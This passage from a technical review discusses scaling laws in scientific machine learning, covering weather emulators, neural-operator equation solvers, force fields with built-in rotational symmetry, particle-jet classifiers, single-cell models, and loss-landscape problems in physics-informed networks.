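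They then tested the laws beyond the fitted range with two runs. The first had 385 million parameters and used 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, about six passes through the record. The second had 1.24 billion parameters and used 2.25 × 10^21 FLOPs, about 14 passes. Extrapolating from the loss of 0.0068 at 3 × 10^19 FLOPs with the fitted exponent gives about 0.0041 for the first run and 0.0027 for the second, but both levelled off at about 0.005 on held-out data. The trend line reaches 0.005 at about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the second run used about 18 times as much compute as the trend predicts for that loss.

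The training loss did come close to the projected values, which suggests that the models were overfitting, or learning details of the training years that do not recur. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising, narrowed the gap between training and held-out loss. But the held-out loss then levelled off slightly higher, near 0.006, and the team stopped that run early. They conclude that the limited weather record is the most likely cause of the shortfall, though better tuning might reduce it somewhat.

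The same curves could arise if 0.005 were close to the lowest loss any model can reach on new weather. A six-hour forecast from a coarse snapshot has some irreducible error, and a model can go below that level only on the training years it has memorised. Training on more independent weather would separate the two explanations, because the held-out loss would fall only if the amount of data were the limit.

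The weather law is the clearest failed extrapolation among the domains covered so far. It had already failed at five times the largest budget used to fit it, whereas Yin's video models matched their forecast at nearly 100 times the largest budget in their profiles. The weather runs follow a power law over three orders of magnitude in compute, so that form transfers, but only while there is enough data.

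### Solvers trained on simulations

Simulations can always supply more data for equation solvers, so scaling studies of these solvers could in principle avoid this limit. An early study, *Towards Foundation Models for Scientific Machine Learning* (Subramanian, Bhimji and colleagues, 2023), instead tested whether pre-training on some problems reduces the data needed for others. It used Fourier neural operators, networks that process a field as a sum of waves, with 64,000 to 256 million parameters. The equations described steady diffusion, diffusion combined with a flow, and waves, and each had 32,768 solved examples for pre-training.

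The team then tuned the pre-trained networks on new problems whose coefficients lay outside the training range. For diffusion, a pre-trained network needed about 64 examples to reach 1 percent error, while a network trained from scratch needed about 8,000. The benefit of pre-training disappeared when the new problem had as many examples as the pre-training set. Larger networks had lower errors, and pre-training widened their advantage. A single network pre-trained on all three equations kept most of these gains. The experiment fixed the amount of pre-training data and measured the error after tuning, so it provides no scaling law for the pre-training loss.

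*PDEformer-2* (2025) fits a power law to its error as a function of training length. It reports straight lines on logarithmic axes for three test sets during a run that stopped early, and extrapolates them to estimate how much training the released model had received. It does not compare model sizes or datasets, and has no later run to check the extrapolation. In *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* (2025), the error on the tested equations falls steadily with model size, "approximately following a scaling law".

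Other results are less regular. The largest version of *MORPH* (2025), a model for simulations in one to three dimensions, reached a pre-training loss of about 0.02, while two small versions stopped at about 0.09. The paper attributes irregularities in its scaling to insufficient tuning or training time. *Transolver-σ* (2026) varies network width and the amount of training data on Darcy flow, the seepage of a fluid through porous material. Doubling the width from 32 to 64 cut the error by 28 percent, but doubling it from 128 to 256 cut the error by only 6 percent. Using five times the training data cut the error by 20 percent. A single power law doesn't fit the width results, and because the study changed one resource at a time, it can't show whether the larger networks had too little data. *Geometry Meets Physics* (2026) compares two designs on simulated airflow around cars. One improved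 consistently with size, while the other tended to overfit as it grew.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks five model families on eight kinds of physical behaviour. The team tuned small, medium and large pre-trained versions of each family on the same amount of data. In 25 percent of cases, a medium or large version had a higher error than the small one. Among networks of the same size, pre-training raised the error in 15 of the 40 pairs of family and equation (37.5 percent). The errors were measured after tuning, and the larger versions may have needed more data than they got. Still, a developer could not rely on a larger model to have a lower error, as in language modelling.

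None of these studies trained models across a grid of sizes and data amounts on one pre-training task, fitted a loss surface, and tested its predictions on a larger run. They therefore leave the general law untested here but do not contradict it.

### What theory predicts for operators

Theorists have derived how fast the error of a neural operator can be guaranteed to fall. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws of Deep ReLU and Deep Operator Network*, analysed DeepONet, a network that builds the solution from a set of learned functions and chooses their weights according to the input. They assume only that a small change in the input causes at most a proportionally small change in the solution. With n training examples, the guaranteed squared error then falls as:

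(log n / log log n)^(−2/d)

Here d is the number of dimensions over which the input function varies. The guaranteed error falls far more slowly than it would under a power law. Ignoring the slowly changing denominator, halving it would require going from a million examples to about 300 million when d = 1, and to about a trillion when d = 2. The decline is so slow because a function has infinitely many degrees of freedom, which makes the input space much larger than any space of images.

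The prediction becomes an ordinary power law if the inputs are simple. If every input function is a combination of k fixed functions and the solution varies over m dimensions, the squared error falls as n^(−2/(2 + k + m)), up to a logarithmic factor. With k = 10 and m = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the squared error takes 128 times the data. As in the theory of images, the power law arises because the data vary in only a few independent directions.

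Both results are guarantees for the hardest operator in a broad class, and real equations can be much easier to learn. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by de Hoop's group that found power laws between error and the amount of training data for several individual equations. They also cite a 2021 result for DeepONet in which error fell exponentially with dataset size while the dataset was small, then as a power law once it was larger. The DeepONet result is an example of the fast initial learning that the spectral theory allows for simple physical systems.

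A foundation model must also cope with equations it has never seen, and this is why variety can count for more than the number of samples. Weihs and Schaeffer (2026), in *Generalization Bounds and Statistical Guarantees for Multi-Task and Multiple Operator Learning*, consider a dataset with n_a equations, n_u inputs for each equation and n_x measured points for each input. Their bound on the error on new cases includes these two terms:

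K / (n_a n_u n_x) + K / n_a

K measures the complexity of the network. More inputs or finer measurements reduce only the first term. The second term falls only with more equations, so running more simulations of one equation does not reduce it.

The same effect appears when estimating an average. Suppose a quantity has a variance of 1 between equations and a variance of 1 between simulations of the same equation. With 100 equations and 100 simulations of each, the estimated average has a variance of 1/100 + 1/10,000, or 0.0101. With 1,000 equations and 10 simulations of each, the total is still 10,000 simulations, but the variance is 0.0011, about a ninth as large.

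The first error bound for learning many equations fell even more slowly with n_a than the logarithmic bound for a single equation. *Multiple Neural Operators Achieve Near-Optimal Rates for Multi-Task Learning* (Weihs and Schaeffer, 2026) closes most of that gap and proves that learning many operators together follows the same kind of scaling as learning one. It also proves that, for some operators, any network of the kinds studied must grow exponentially in size as the target error shrinks. The bounds therefore fall too slowly to predict the exponent of a real solver, but they are useful in practice for showing which kind of data reduces which part of the error.

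Some experiments support the importance of variety. Sun, Zhang and Schaeffer (2024) report in *LeMON* that pre-training on families of equations with distinct properties markedly improved results on unseen equations. Liu and colleagues describe a rough scaling law in that work, with test error falling as the number of families grows. They argue that scaling in this field depends on increasing variety, because the successive states of a simulation depend on one another and so are not independent samples. The same applies to hourly weather data. Schaeffer co-wrote all these papers on variety, so tests by other groups would add a good deal.

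*Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) compares training sets of 10,000 to 200,000 synthetic systems for a model that infers such equations from observations, with its size fixed at about 1.3 million parameters. Larger sets helped most consistently when the model had to predict behaviour it had not observed, especially from corrupted data. The gains diminished beyond about 100,000 systems, and the paper suggests that the small network had become the limit. In the Chinchilla loss formula, this would mean that the data term has shrunk until the size term dominates, the opposite of the weather emulators' problem, and that adding parameters should help again.

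## Built-in structure in force-field, particle-physics and cell models

Uneven tuning may explain part of the spread in the five weather emulators' slopes, so those results do not settle whether a network's design can change the scaling exponent. Force fields allow a more direct test, because designers can build different amounts of physics into several versions of a network, train them on the same molecules and compare the slopes.

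### Force fields and rotated molecules

A machine-learned force field takes the type and position of each atom in a molecule and predicts the molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give the same quantities, but they are slow, and a simulation of a moving molecule needs new forces at every time step. Researchers therefore train a network on molecules whose energies and forces they have already calculated. The atoms' types and positions determine these quantities, so the loss floor should be close to zero, as it is for other fully observed simulations.

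Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms by the same angle. Suppose two identical atoms sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), slightly farther apart than their equilibrium distance, so that they attract each other and the force on the first atom is (−2, 0). After a quarter turn anticlockwise, that atom is at (0, 1) and the force on it is (0, −2). An equivariant network follows this rule exactly for every molecule and every angle, whatever its weights are. An unconstrained network has no built-in link between the two sets of coordinates, so it has to learn the rule from examples.

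### Four networks on the same molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four network designs on 34 million molecules, showing each model every molecule once. They counted the molecules' atoms, about 920 million in total, as tokens. In all four designs, neighbouring atoms exchange messages over several layers, but each design treats rotation differently. The tensors in the last row of the table describe the arrangement of an atom's neighbours in finer angular detail than a vector can.

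| Network | Treatment of rotation | Parameters (millions) | Size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None built in | 0.2–79 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.2–63 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.3–8.3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors that turn with the molecule | 0.4–3.7 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

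The loss followed a power law for every design, but the slopes differed by a factor of nearly three. Halving the loss takes about 130 times the compute for the unconstrained network and less than six times for eSEN. On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's loss falls from 0.93 at 10^15 FLOPs to 0.40 at 4 × 10^17 FLOPs, while eSEN's falls from 0.70 to 0.06, so the advantage of the built-in structure grows with scale. The slopes ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of processor time, which is less favourable to equivariant networks because they use the hardware less efficiently.

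The best split of compute between model size and data hardly depends on the network design. The size and data exponents rise together from one network to the next, so the allocation exponent for model size stays between 0.48 and 0.53 across all four. Model size and data should therefore grow at nearly the same rate, as in language models.

Teaching the unconstrained network about rotation did not give it a steeper slope. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried three ways of doing this:

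- They added a penalty for wrong predictions on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly and the size exponent fell, which left the compute exponent unchanged, and each molecule now took six times the compute.
- They trained on 1 percent of the data for 100 passes. Without rotated copies the network overfitted and left the power law, and with them it returned to the same exponent of 0.14.
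- They averaged the predictions of a finished model over many rotations. This lowered the loss slightly, and the size exponent did not change.

Equivariance alone does not explain the differences in slope. GemNet-OC respects rotation in the simplest way, using only distances and angles, but has steeper slopes than EGNN, which carries vectors. GemNet-OC's messages combine four atoms at a time, so the exponent may depend on how much geometry each layer can process. In a cleaner comparison that varied one setting within eSEN, raising the highest tensor order from 2 to 4 increased the compute exponent.

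The steepest slopes also come from the narrowest range of sizes. The eSEN models span an eightfold range because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh stopped when one processor ran out of memory, and the uncertainty range for eSEN's data exponent is 0.66 to 0.89. They also assumed a loss floor of zero. This assumption is unlikely to have created the gap in slopes, because subtracting a positive floor would steepen eSEN's curve the most, since it has the lowest loss. A floor could still flatten that curve at larger scales than they tested.

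### The argument that constraints hold scaling back

A year earlier, Qu and Krishnapriyan (2024) had argued the opposite in *The Importance of Being Scalable*. They held that elaborate physical constraints keep models small, restrict what they can learn and need operations that run poorly on graphics processors, so the performance of constrained models should eventually plateau. Their argument resembles computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods able to use more compute end up beating methods built on human knowledge of a problem.

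Qu and Krishnapriyan's main experiment used EquiformerV2, a leading equivariant network, and 2 million examples of atoms on catalysts. EquiformerV2's developers had reported lower errors with higher-order tensors, but the higher-order versions also had more parameters. When Qu and Krishnapriyan gave the lower-order versions about as many parameters, many had errors comparable to those of the order-6 version. A version whose features did not depend on rotation also had comparable errors. Extra parameters helped most in the attention layers.

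They then built EScAIP, an attention-based network that ran at least ten times faster than existing models, used a fifth of the memory, and had the lowest errors on several benchmarks. It also learned to rotate its predicted forces with the test structure almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 is exact.

Qu and Krishnapriyan compared errors at one dataset size, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared the slopes of learning curves. Suppose two networks have the same error at 2 million examples, and their errors then fall with data exponents of 0.31 and 0.75. At 34 million examples, the second network's error is 3.5 times lower, but a comparison at 2 million would not show this difference.

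The networks also differed. EScAIP receives distances and a rotation-independent summary of bond directions, so it is closer to GemNet-OC than to the unconstrained network, which works from raw differences in position. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested no attention-based design of this kind, and the plain Transformer they tried failed to learn. They measured the compute used in training, whereas Qu and Krishnapriyan stressed the speed and memory use of the trained model, which matter a great deal when it has to run at every step of a simulation.

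Only Ngo and Ravanbakhsh have direct evidence on the slope, and it favours built-in structure. But their eSEN models stopped at 3.7 million parameters for lack of memory, the kind of practical limit Qu and Krishnapriyan warned about. Other groups' results partly disagree. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report that Brehmer's group found a larger size exponent for unconstrained networks on a different geometric task. Wood's group, using the eSEN design on a mixture of materials and molecules, found that model size should grow faster than data.

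In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein, Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2026) treat the value of built-in symmetry as unsettled. They write that the efficiency gains from equivariance often disappear when researchers control for the number of parameters, and that learning the symmetry from data may be more efficient at very large scale. But they also reproduce an experiment on water in which the error fell faster with more data when the network used higher-order tensors. They describe robust scaling laws for force fields as still under-explored compared with those for language models.

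### Jet classifiers and their input features

Particle physicists have a similar disagreement but start from the opposite position, with abundant simulated data and mostly small models. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produce quarks and gluons, which reach the detector as narrow sprays of particles called jets. A jet classifier estimates which kind of particle started a jet. Its loss is the same log loss used for text, applied to the jet's label.

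Batson and Kahn (2025), in *Scaling laws in jet classification*, trained six classifiers to distinguish top-quark jets from ordinary ones, using up to 1.2 million simulated jets. The loss fell as a power law for all six, but the data exponents ranged from 0.037 to 0.105. The ranking of the classifiers changed five times as the training set grew, so the best classifier depended on the dataset size.

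These exponents come from fits that assume no floor. For the two neural networks among the six, fitting a floor raised the exponents from 0.064 and 0.101 to 0.31 and 0.19, which reversed their order. Batson and Kahn also tested the spectral theory, in which a steeper spectrum in the data should produce a steeper loss curve. Of their two main ways of representing a jet, the one with the steeper spectrum had the shallower loss curve.

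Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, fitted the full Chinchilla surface for a Transformer that sorts simulated jets into ten classes:

L(N, D) = 0.32 + 11.27 / N^0.44 + 7.22 / D^0.22

Here D is the number of jets. For a model with a million parameters that sees 100 million jets once, the size term is 0.026 and the data term is 0.126, so the shortage of data adds about five times as much to the loss as the small model size does. The compute exponent is 0.15, the same as on the original Chinchilla surface for text, but compute should be split differently between model size and data. Model size should grow as compute to the power 0.33, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about twice as large and train on nearly five times as many jets.

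Changing the input features moved the floor much more than the slope:

| Input for each jet | Floor | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 features of 40 particles | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 21 features of 10 particles | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 21 features of 40 particles | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 21 features of 128 particles | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Richer inputs should lower the floor in this way, as in the simulated-ball example. The stable exponent supports the view that the data fix the slope, unlike the force-field results. But here the team changed the inputs to a single network design, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh changed the design.

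Vigl and colleagues also measured how much repeating data helps, since simulating jets takes a lot of compute. Several passes over a fixed set of jets lowered the loss and left the data exponent about the same. Reaching a given loss this way took roughly ten times as much compute as training once on fresh jets, and extra passes eventually stopped helping.

In the March 2026 seminar *Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics*, Vigl (2026) presented the same approach for GN3, the jet classifier of ATLAS, one of the large detectors at the LHC. To test the fitted surface, the team trained a model with 86 million parameters on about 7.7 billion jets, using 4 × 10^20 FLOPs, several hundred times the roughly 10^18 typical in the field. Vigl reported that the result matched the prediction, without giving the size of the error, and concluded that scale is the main driver of performance. The test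 supports extrapolation for one network design, but it does not show whether a design with more built-in physics would have a steeper slope.

### How pre-training data changes the split

Simulators also let physicists choose what the training data contain. Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, used this freedom to change the best split of compute. They pre-trained Transformers with 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters on 25.6 million simulated jets, then trained them further on the ten-class task that Vigl and colleagues had used. They varied only the pre-training mixture of ordinary jets, which come from light quarks and gluons, and jets from hypothetical heavy particles that decay into two, three or four parts. Many of the jets in the final task also come from particles that decay this way.

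The table gives the exponent with which the best model size grows with compute in the second stage of training.

| Pre-training jets | From iso-FLOP profiles | From the parametric fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.517 | 0.539 |
| Ordinary only | 0.526 | 0.425 |
| Ordinary and two-part | 0.265 | 0.288 |
| Ordinary and three- or four-part | 0.283 | 0.311 |
| All kinds | 0.224 | 0.249 |

When compute increases tenfold, the optimal model without pre-training is 3.3 times as large and trains on 3.0 times as many jets. With pre-training on all kinds of jets, it is 1.7 times as large and trains on 6 times as many. Uslu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns in pre-training substitutes for parameters, so developers should use extra compute to train on more data.

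The direction of the effect is convincing, because both fitting methods show it for every mixture that includes the heavy particles. Ordinary jets barely changed the exponent in the main analysis but lowered it by 0.11 in the parametric fit. Uslu and colleagues describe the parametric fits as poor. The useful mixtures were both more varied and more similar to the final task, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two properties.

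The tilt need not mean that the size or data exponent changed. If well-matched pre-training jets count as extra examples, each model starts with up to 25.6 million examples outside the second-stage budget. These would help large models most at small budgets, where they outnumber the new examples. The best model size would then start high and grow slowly, even on an unchanged loss surface. These fits use the test loss after the second stage, so they describe how pre-training data affect later training, not the pre-training loss itself.

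The baseline without pre-training is uncertain too. On the same ten-class task, Uslu and colleagues found an exponent of 0.52 for model size, while the surface fitted by Vigl and colleagues implies 0.33. The two teams used different input features, learning rates and fitting methods. The 0.19 gap between their exponents is about two thirds as large as the effect of pre-training. Uslu and colleagues also quote exponents of 0.68 for model size and 0.07 for data from the ATLAS collaboration's study of jet classification. Those exponents imply that nearly all extra compute should go to data.

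Data composition also matters for force fields. Creed and colleagues cite a case in which models trained on 400,000 carefully chosen structures matched or outperformed models trained on a set 250 times larger.

### Predicting the next particle in a jet

Classifying jets and generating them lead to very different scaling results. Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, trained a language-style Transformer on about 180 million real jets recorded at the LHC. A frozen encoder turned each particle into one of 32,768 codes, and the model predicted each particle's code from those before it. With models of 25,000 to 85 million parameters, they found:

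L(N) = 7.193 + 4.15 / N^0.43

The size exponent is almost the same as for jet classification, but larger models have very little left to gain. A model that gave every code the same probability would have a loss of 10.40, and training can lower this by at most 3.2. Amram and colleagues call this range the learnable window, and their smallest model already covered 98 percent of it. They calculate a window of 8.7 for the Chinchilla text models, which have a vocabulary of similar size. At the lowest achievable loss, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,330 equally likely codes, compared with about five for text.

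The window was so small that the team learned little from the other resources. The data exponent of 0.74 depends mostly on the smallest training set. The iso-FLOP profiles were nearly flat, and the team does not trust the model-size exponent of 0.92 derived from them.

Amram and colleagues suggest that the quantum randomness of jets makes individual particles hard to predict. They also suspect that sorting the particles by momentum adds to the difficulty. Sorting this way mixes up the branches of the process that produced the particles, so the previous particle may be a poor clue to the next. If so, part of the measured floor comes from the task design, and a better ordering would lower it.

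### Single cells

Biologists have also disagreed about whether more data helps. A single-cell measurement records how active each gene is in one cell, and several groups have trained foundation models on millions of such measurements. Three of these groups reported that the benefit of more data was unclear or levelled off early, and concluded that the variety of cells mattered more than scale.

Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, varied model size and data independently. A frozen encoder compresses the activity of 18,080 genes in a cell into eight codes, each with 256 possible values. A Transformer then reads 32 cells of the same type in a row and predicts each code from the earlier ones. They fitted 22 combinations of size and data, from 1.3 million to 84 million parameters and from 38 million to 362 million cells:

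L(N, D) = 2.90 + 20,500 / N^0.81 + 4,280 / D^0.57

The compute exponent is 0.33, so halving the reducible loss takes about eight times the compute, compared with about 50 times on the refitted text surface. Model size should grow as compute to the power 0.41 and data as compute to the power 0.59.

Sharipov and colleagues held four runs out of the fit, and the formula predicted their losses within 0.5 percent. This check is useful but limited, because the irreducible floor makes up most of the loss. For the run with the most data, the formula gave 2.960 and the measured loss was 2.948, an error of about a quarter of the reducible loss at that point. That run also processed a billion cells from a training pool of about 160 million, so D counts repeated cells as well as new ones.

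The surface could explain the plateaus. The smallest model cannot get below a loss of about 3.13, however many cells it is trained on, because its size term is 0.23. A team that added data to a model of fixed size would see the loss level off and could conclude that data had stopped helping. Sharipov and colleagues did not rerun the other groups' models, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. They also kept the mixture of tissues and cell types fixed, so the experiment does not test the claim about variety.

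### What a changed slope counts against

The next table collects the exponents for the domains in which teams varied both model size and data.

| Models | Size exponent | Data exponent | Growth of best model size with compute | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Force field, unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
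| Force field, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Jet classification, ten classes | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Jet classification, ATLAS | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Single cells | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The differences in slope are compatible with the transfer of the functional form, since each of these losses fits a power law with or without a floor, but they are evidence against shared constants. The force-field results are also evidence against the stronger theory that the data alone determine the exponent. Hestness and colleagues had found that a better design lowers the curve without changing its steepness, but in the force fields a better design lowered the curve and changed its steepness.

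Symmetry removes too few dimensions from the data to explain the rise in the data exponent, if the exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension. The average molecule in the experiment has 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them. Removing three of 81 dimensions would raise the exponent by 4 percent. Even if the molecules varied in only ten independent directions, removing three would raise it by only 43 percent. The measured exponent rose by about 140 percent from the unconstrained network to eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry probably does more than reduce the dimension, and that a theory of its effect is still missing.

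A fitted scaling law can then be extrapolated only for the design it was measured on. This condition is easy to miss in language modelling, which settled on the Transformer early, but designs in the sciences are still changing. The fitted laws imply that a hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss of an unconstrained force field by 48 percent and that of eSEN by 84 percent, so a forecast based on compute alone could be badly wrong if developers switch from one to the other.

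## Loss landscapes and whether training reaches a low loss

A fitted scaling law depends on the training method as well as the network design, because researchers can measure only the loss at which the optimiser stopped. If poor training raised the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, the curve would shift up but keep its slope. If the percentage changes with size, the slope changes, and the effect of poor optimisation looks like a property of the data. The text models that Porian's group retuned are one example. How close an optimiser gets to the lowest loss depends on the shape of the loss landscape over the model's weights.

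### Curvature and connectivity

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of weights. It describes how the loss landscape curves around a given set of weights, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. At a sharp minimum, a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. Sharpness is usually measured by the largest eigenvalue or by the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

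The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, ignoring signs. A landscape with a large condition number is called ill-conditioned. It resembles a valley with steep sides and an almost level bottom. An optimiser must take small steps to avoid bouncing between the sides, so it moves slowly along the bottom.

Curvature describes the surroundings of only one trained model. Mode connectivity compares two models that started from different random weights. A program searches for a curve through the space of weights that joins the two and keeps the loss low all the way, then computes:

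mc = ½ (L₁ + L₂) − L_path

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two models, and L_path is the loss at the point on the curve where it differs most from their average. If both models have a training error of 4 percent and the error on the best path rises to 15 percent, mc is −11, and a barrier separates the two minima. A value near zero means a low-loss path joins them. A positive value means the path passes through models with lower loss than either end, so training stopped too early.

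### Four phases in image classifiers

Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained thousands of networks to see how these measures change. In the main experiment, they trained an image classifier on small photographs and varied its width and the number of images per training step. Fewer images per step make each step noisier. The results fell into four regions with fairly sharp boundaries:

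| Phase | Typical setting | Training loss | Curvature | Between separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Narrow network, noisy training | High | Sharp | Barriers |
| II | Wide network, noisy training | High | Sharp | Low-loss paths, but training stopped above them |
| III | Narrow network, quiet training | Low | Flat | Barriers |
| IV | Wide network, quiet training | Low | Flat | Low-loss paths |

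Test accuracy was highest in the part of Phase IV where separately trained networks gave similar outputs. Curvature alone could not predict test accuracy, since Phase III was about as flat as Phase IV but less accurate. When Yang and colleagues gave 10 percent of the training images random labels, a band of low accuracy appeared between the phases. Along some lines through the phase diagram, accuracy rose with width, fell, and then rose again. Scaling runs that crossed such a band would not follow a single power law.

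Wider networks were better connected. More data made separately trained networks more alike, but it also increased the curvature and worsened connectivity, so a larger dataset needed a larger model to keep the landscape connected. Transformers trained to translate German into English stayed poorly connected at every width tested, up to 512. Yang and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, but Hestness and colleagues had found a power law for the same translation task with other networks, so poor connectivity does not seem to rule out regular scaling.

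Later tools combine these measures. *LossLens* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws trained networks as a graph that shows which minima connect and which networks behave alike, with a detailed view of the landscape around each network. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of smoothness called SMAD, which is the average depth of the basins in a slice of the landscape, with wider basins given more weight. Depth is measured from each minimum to the lowest pass out of it. A lower SMAD means a smoother landscape.

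SMAD and the Hessian trace sometimes disagree, and no single number yet measures how easy a loss landscape is to train on. In one language model, SMAD fell between training steps 20,000 and 40,000 while the trace rose. For two networks that predict molecular properties, differences in the trace tracked differences in accuracy across ten properties (rank correlation −0.77), but differences in SMAD did not.

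### Networks that learn from an equation

Physics-informed networks are the clearest case of a landscape that blocks training. An equivariant force field has physics built into its design, but a physics-informed network has it in the loss. The convection equation, for example, describes a wave that travels at speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

Here u is the height of the wave at position x and time t. The network receives x and t and outputs an estimate û. Its loss is:

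L = average of (û − u₀)² + λ × average of (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² + boundary term

The first average compares the network's output at time zero with the known starting wave u₀. The second, the equation term, measures how badly the output violates the equation at thousands of points in space and time, and λ sets its weight. The boundary term penalizes differences between the output at the two ends of the region. The exact solution reaches the lowest possible loss, zero, so a network that stops at a high loss is too small or badly trained.

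The derivatives in the equation term make the loss ill-conditioned. Suppose a model is a sum of ten sine waves, from w₁ sin x to w₁₀ sin 10x, and training has to find the ten weights. If the model trains on known values of the solution, the loss has the same curvature in every weight, and a single gradient step of the right size finds them all. If it trains instead on an equation that contains the second derivative of u, the curvatures differ. Differentiating sin kx twice multiplies it by −k², and squaring the result gives a curvature proportional to k⁴, so the relative curvatures range from 1 to 10,000. The steepest direction limits the step size, so the error in w₁ halves only about every 6,900 steps. With 20 waves, the condition number (the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest) is 160,000. Doubling the size of the model therefore makes training about 16 times slower, even though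 the larger model could represent a better solution.

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) showed in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* that training can fail badly on simple equations. They trained a network with four layers of 50 neurons to solve the convection equation, with a sine wave as the starting state. The network learned slow waves but not fast ones. They then trained the same network on a slow wave first and raised the wave speed β in stages, starting each stage from the previous weights.

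| Wave speed β | Relative error, ordinary training | Relative error, starting with slow waves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

The network was the same size both times, so the failure was not due to a lack of capacity. When plotted, the loss landscape looked smooth at β = 1 and increasingly irregular at higher speeds. Reducing λ made the landscape simpler, but the resulting solutions violated the equation.

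In *Challenges in Training PINNs*, Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024) measured the conditioning of the loss on three equations. After training, the largest Hessian eigenvalues were above 1,000 for a reaction equation, 10,000 for convection and 100,000 for a wave equation, while many other eigenvalues were close to zero. The equation term was the worst-conditioned part of the loss, and they proved that an ill-conditioned differential operator leads to an ill-conditioned loss. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) describes a related problem, in which high-order derivatives amplify the noise in an untrained network's output, which corrupts the gradients early in training.

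Preconditioning can remedy this by rescaling each direction by its curvature. In the sine-wave example, it would divide the step for each weight by k⁴. The optimiser L-BFGS estimates such a rescaling from recent steps, and reduced the largest eigenvalues by a factor of at least 1,000. Rathore and colleagues compared Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, with L-BFGS and with Adam followed by L-BFGS, using networks 50 to 400 neurons wide. On convection, the lowest relative error was 6.0 percent with Adam and 0.4 percent with the combination. On the wave equation, it was 35 percent and 5.5 percent. The networks could therefore reach a low loss that Adam alone did not find.

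### Which features of the landscape cause the failures

In *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) mapped these failures across five kinds of scientific model, including networks that learn from solved equations. They varied problem difficulty and the amount of training data, and found three regions for every kind of model. In one, the model trained well. In another, its training loss stayed high, and in the third, it fitted its training points but failed elsewhere. The boundaries between regions were sharpest for physics-informed networks. Better training methods moved the boundaries but did not remove the regions. For example, enforcing the equation as a strict constraint raised the wave speed at which training failed from about 25 to about 50.

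Wang and colleagues also found that sharpness can be misleading. In a successful run on the convection equation, the largest eigenvalue rose steeply while the loss was falling fastest, because the good solutions lay in a narrow valley. Some flat regions had a high loss and gave the optimiser almost no direction. Neither high barriers between minima nor repeated jumps between basins explained the failures. In harder problems, the physics-informed networks jumped less often than an image classifier. Among the usual explanations in landscape studies, poor conditioning therefore has the most support here.

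Researchers disagree about how unusual the loss landscapes of physics-informed networks are. *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reports a much more rugged landscape for a physics-informed network than for one trained on data, after training each for 100,000 steps. In *Taming the Loss Landscape of PINNs with Noisy Feynman-Kac Supervision* (2026), a jagged landscape became smooth when the training data included rough estimates of the solution. But *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (Rowan, 2026) reports that these landscapes share many properties with those of image classifiers. The plots show only a few directions out of thousands, so both sides could be right about the directions they plotted.

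*FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues that the failed solutions are in the same basin as the correct one, and that training stops before reaching it because the arithmetic is too imprecise. This is compatible with poor conditioning, since progress along a nearly flat valley can be too small for low-precision numbers to represent. Michael Mahoney co-wrote the 2021 taxonomy, the convection experiments, both software tools and the 2026 survey of failures, so the separate results from Rathore's and Rowan's groups are particularly useful.

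### Whether larger physics-informed networks do better

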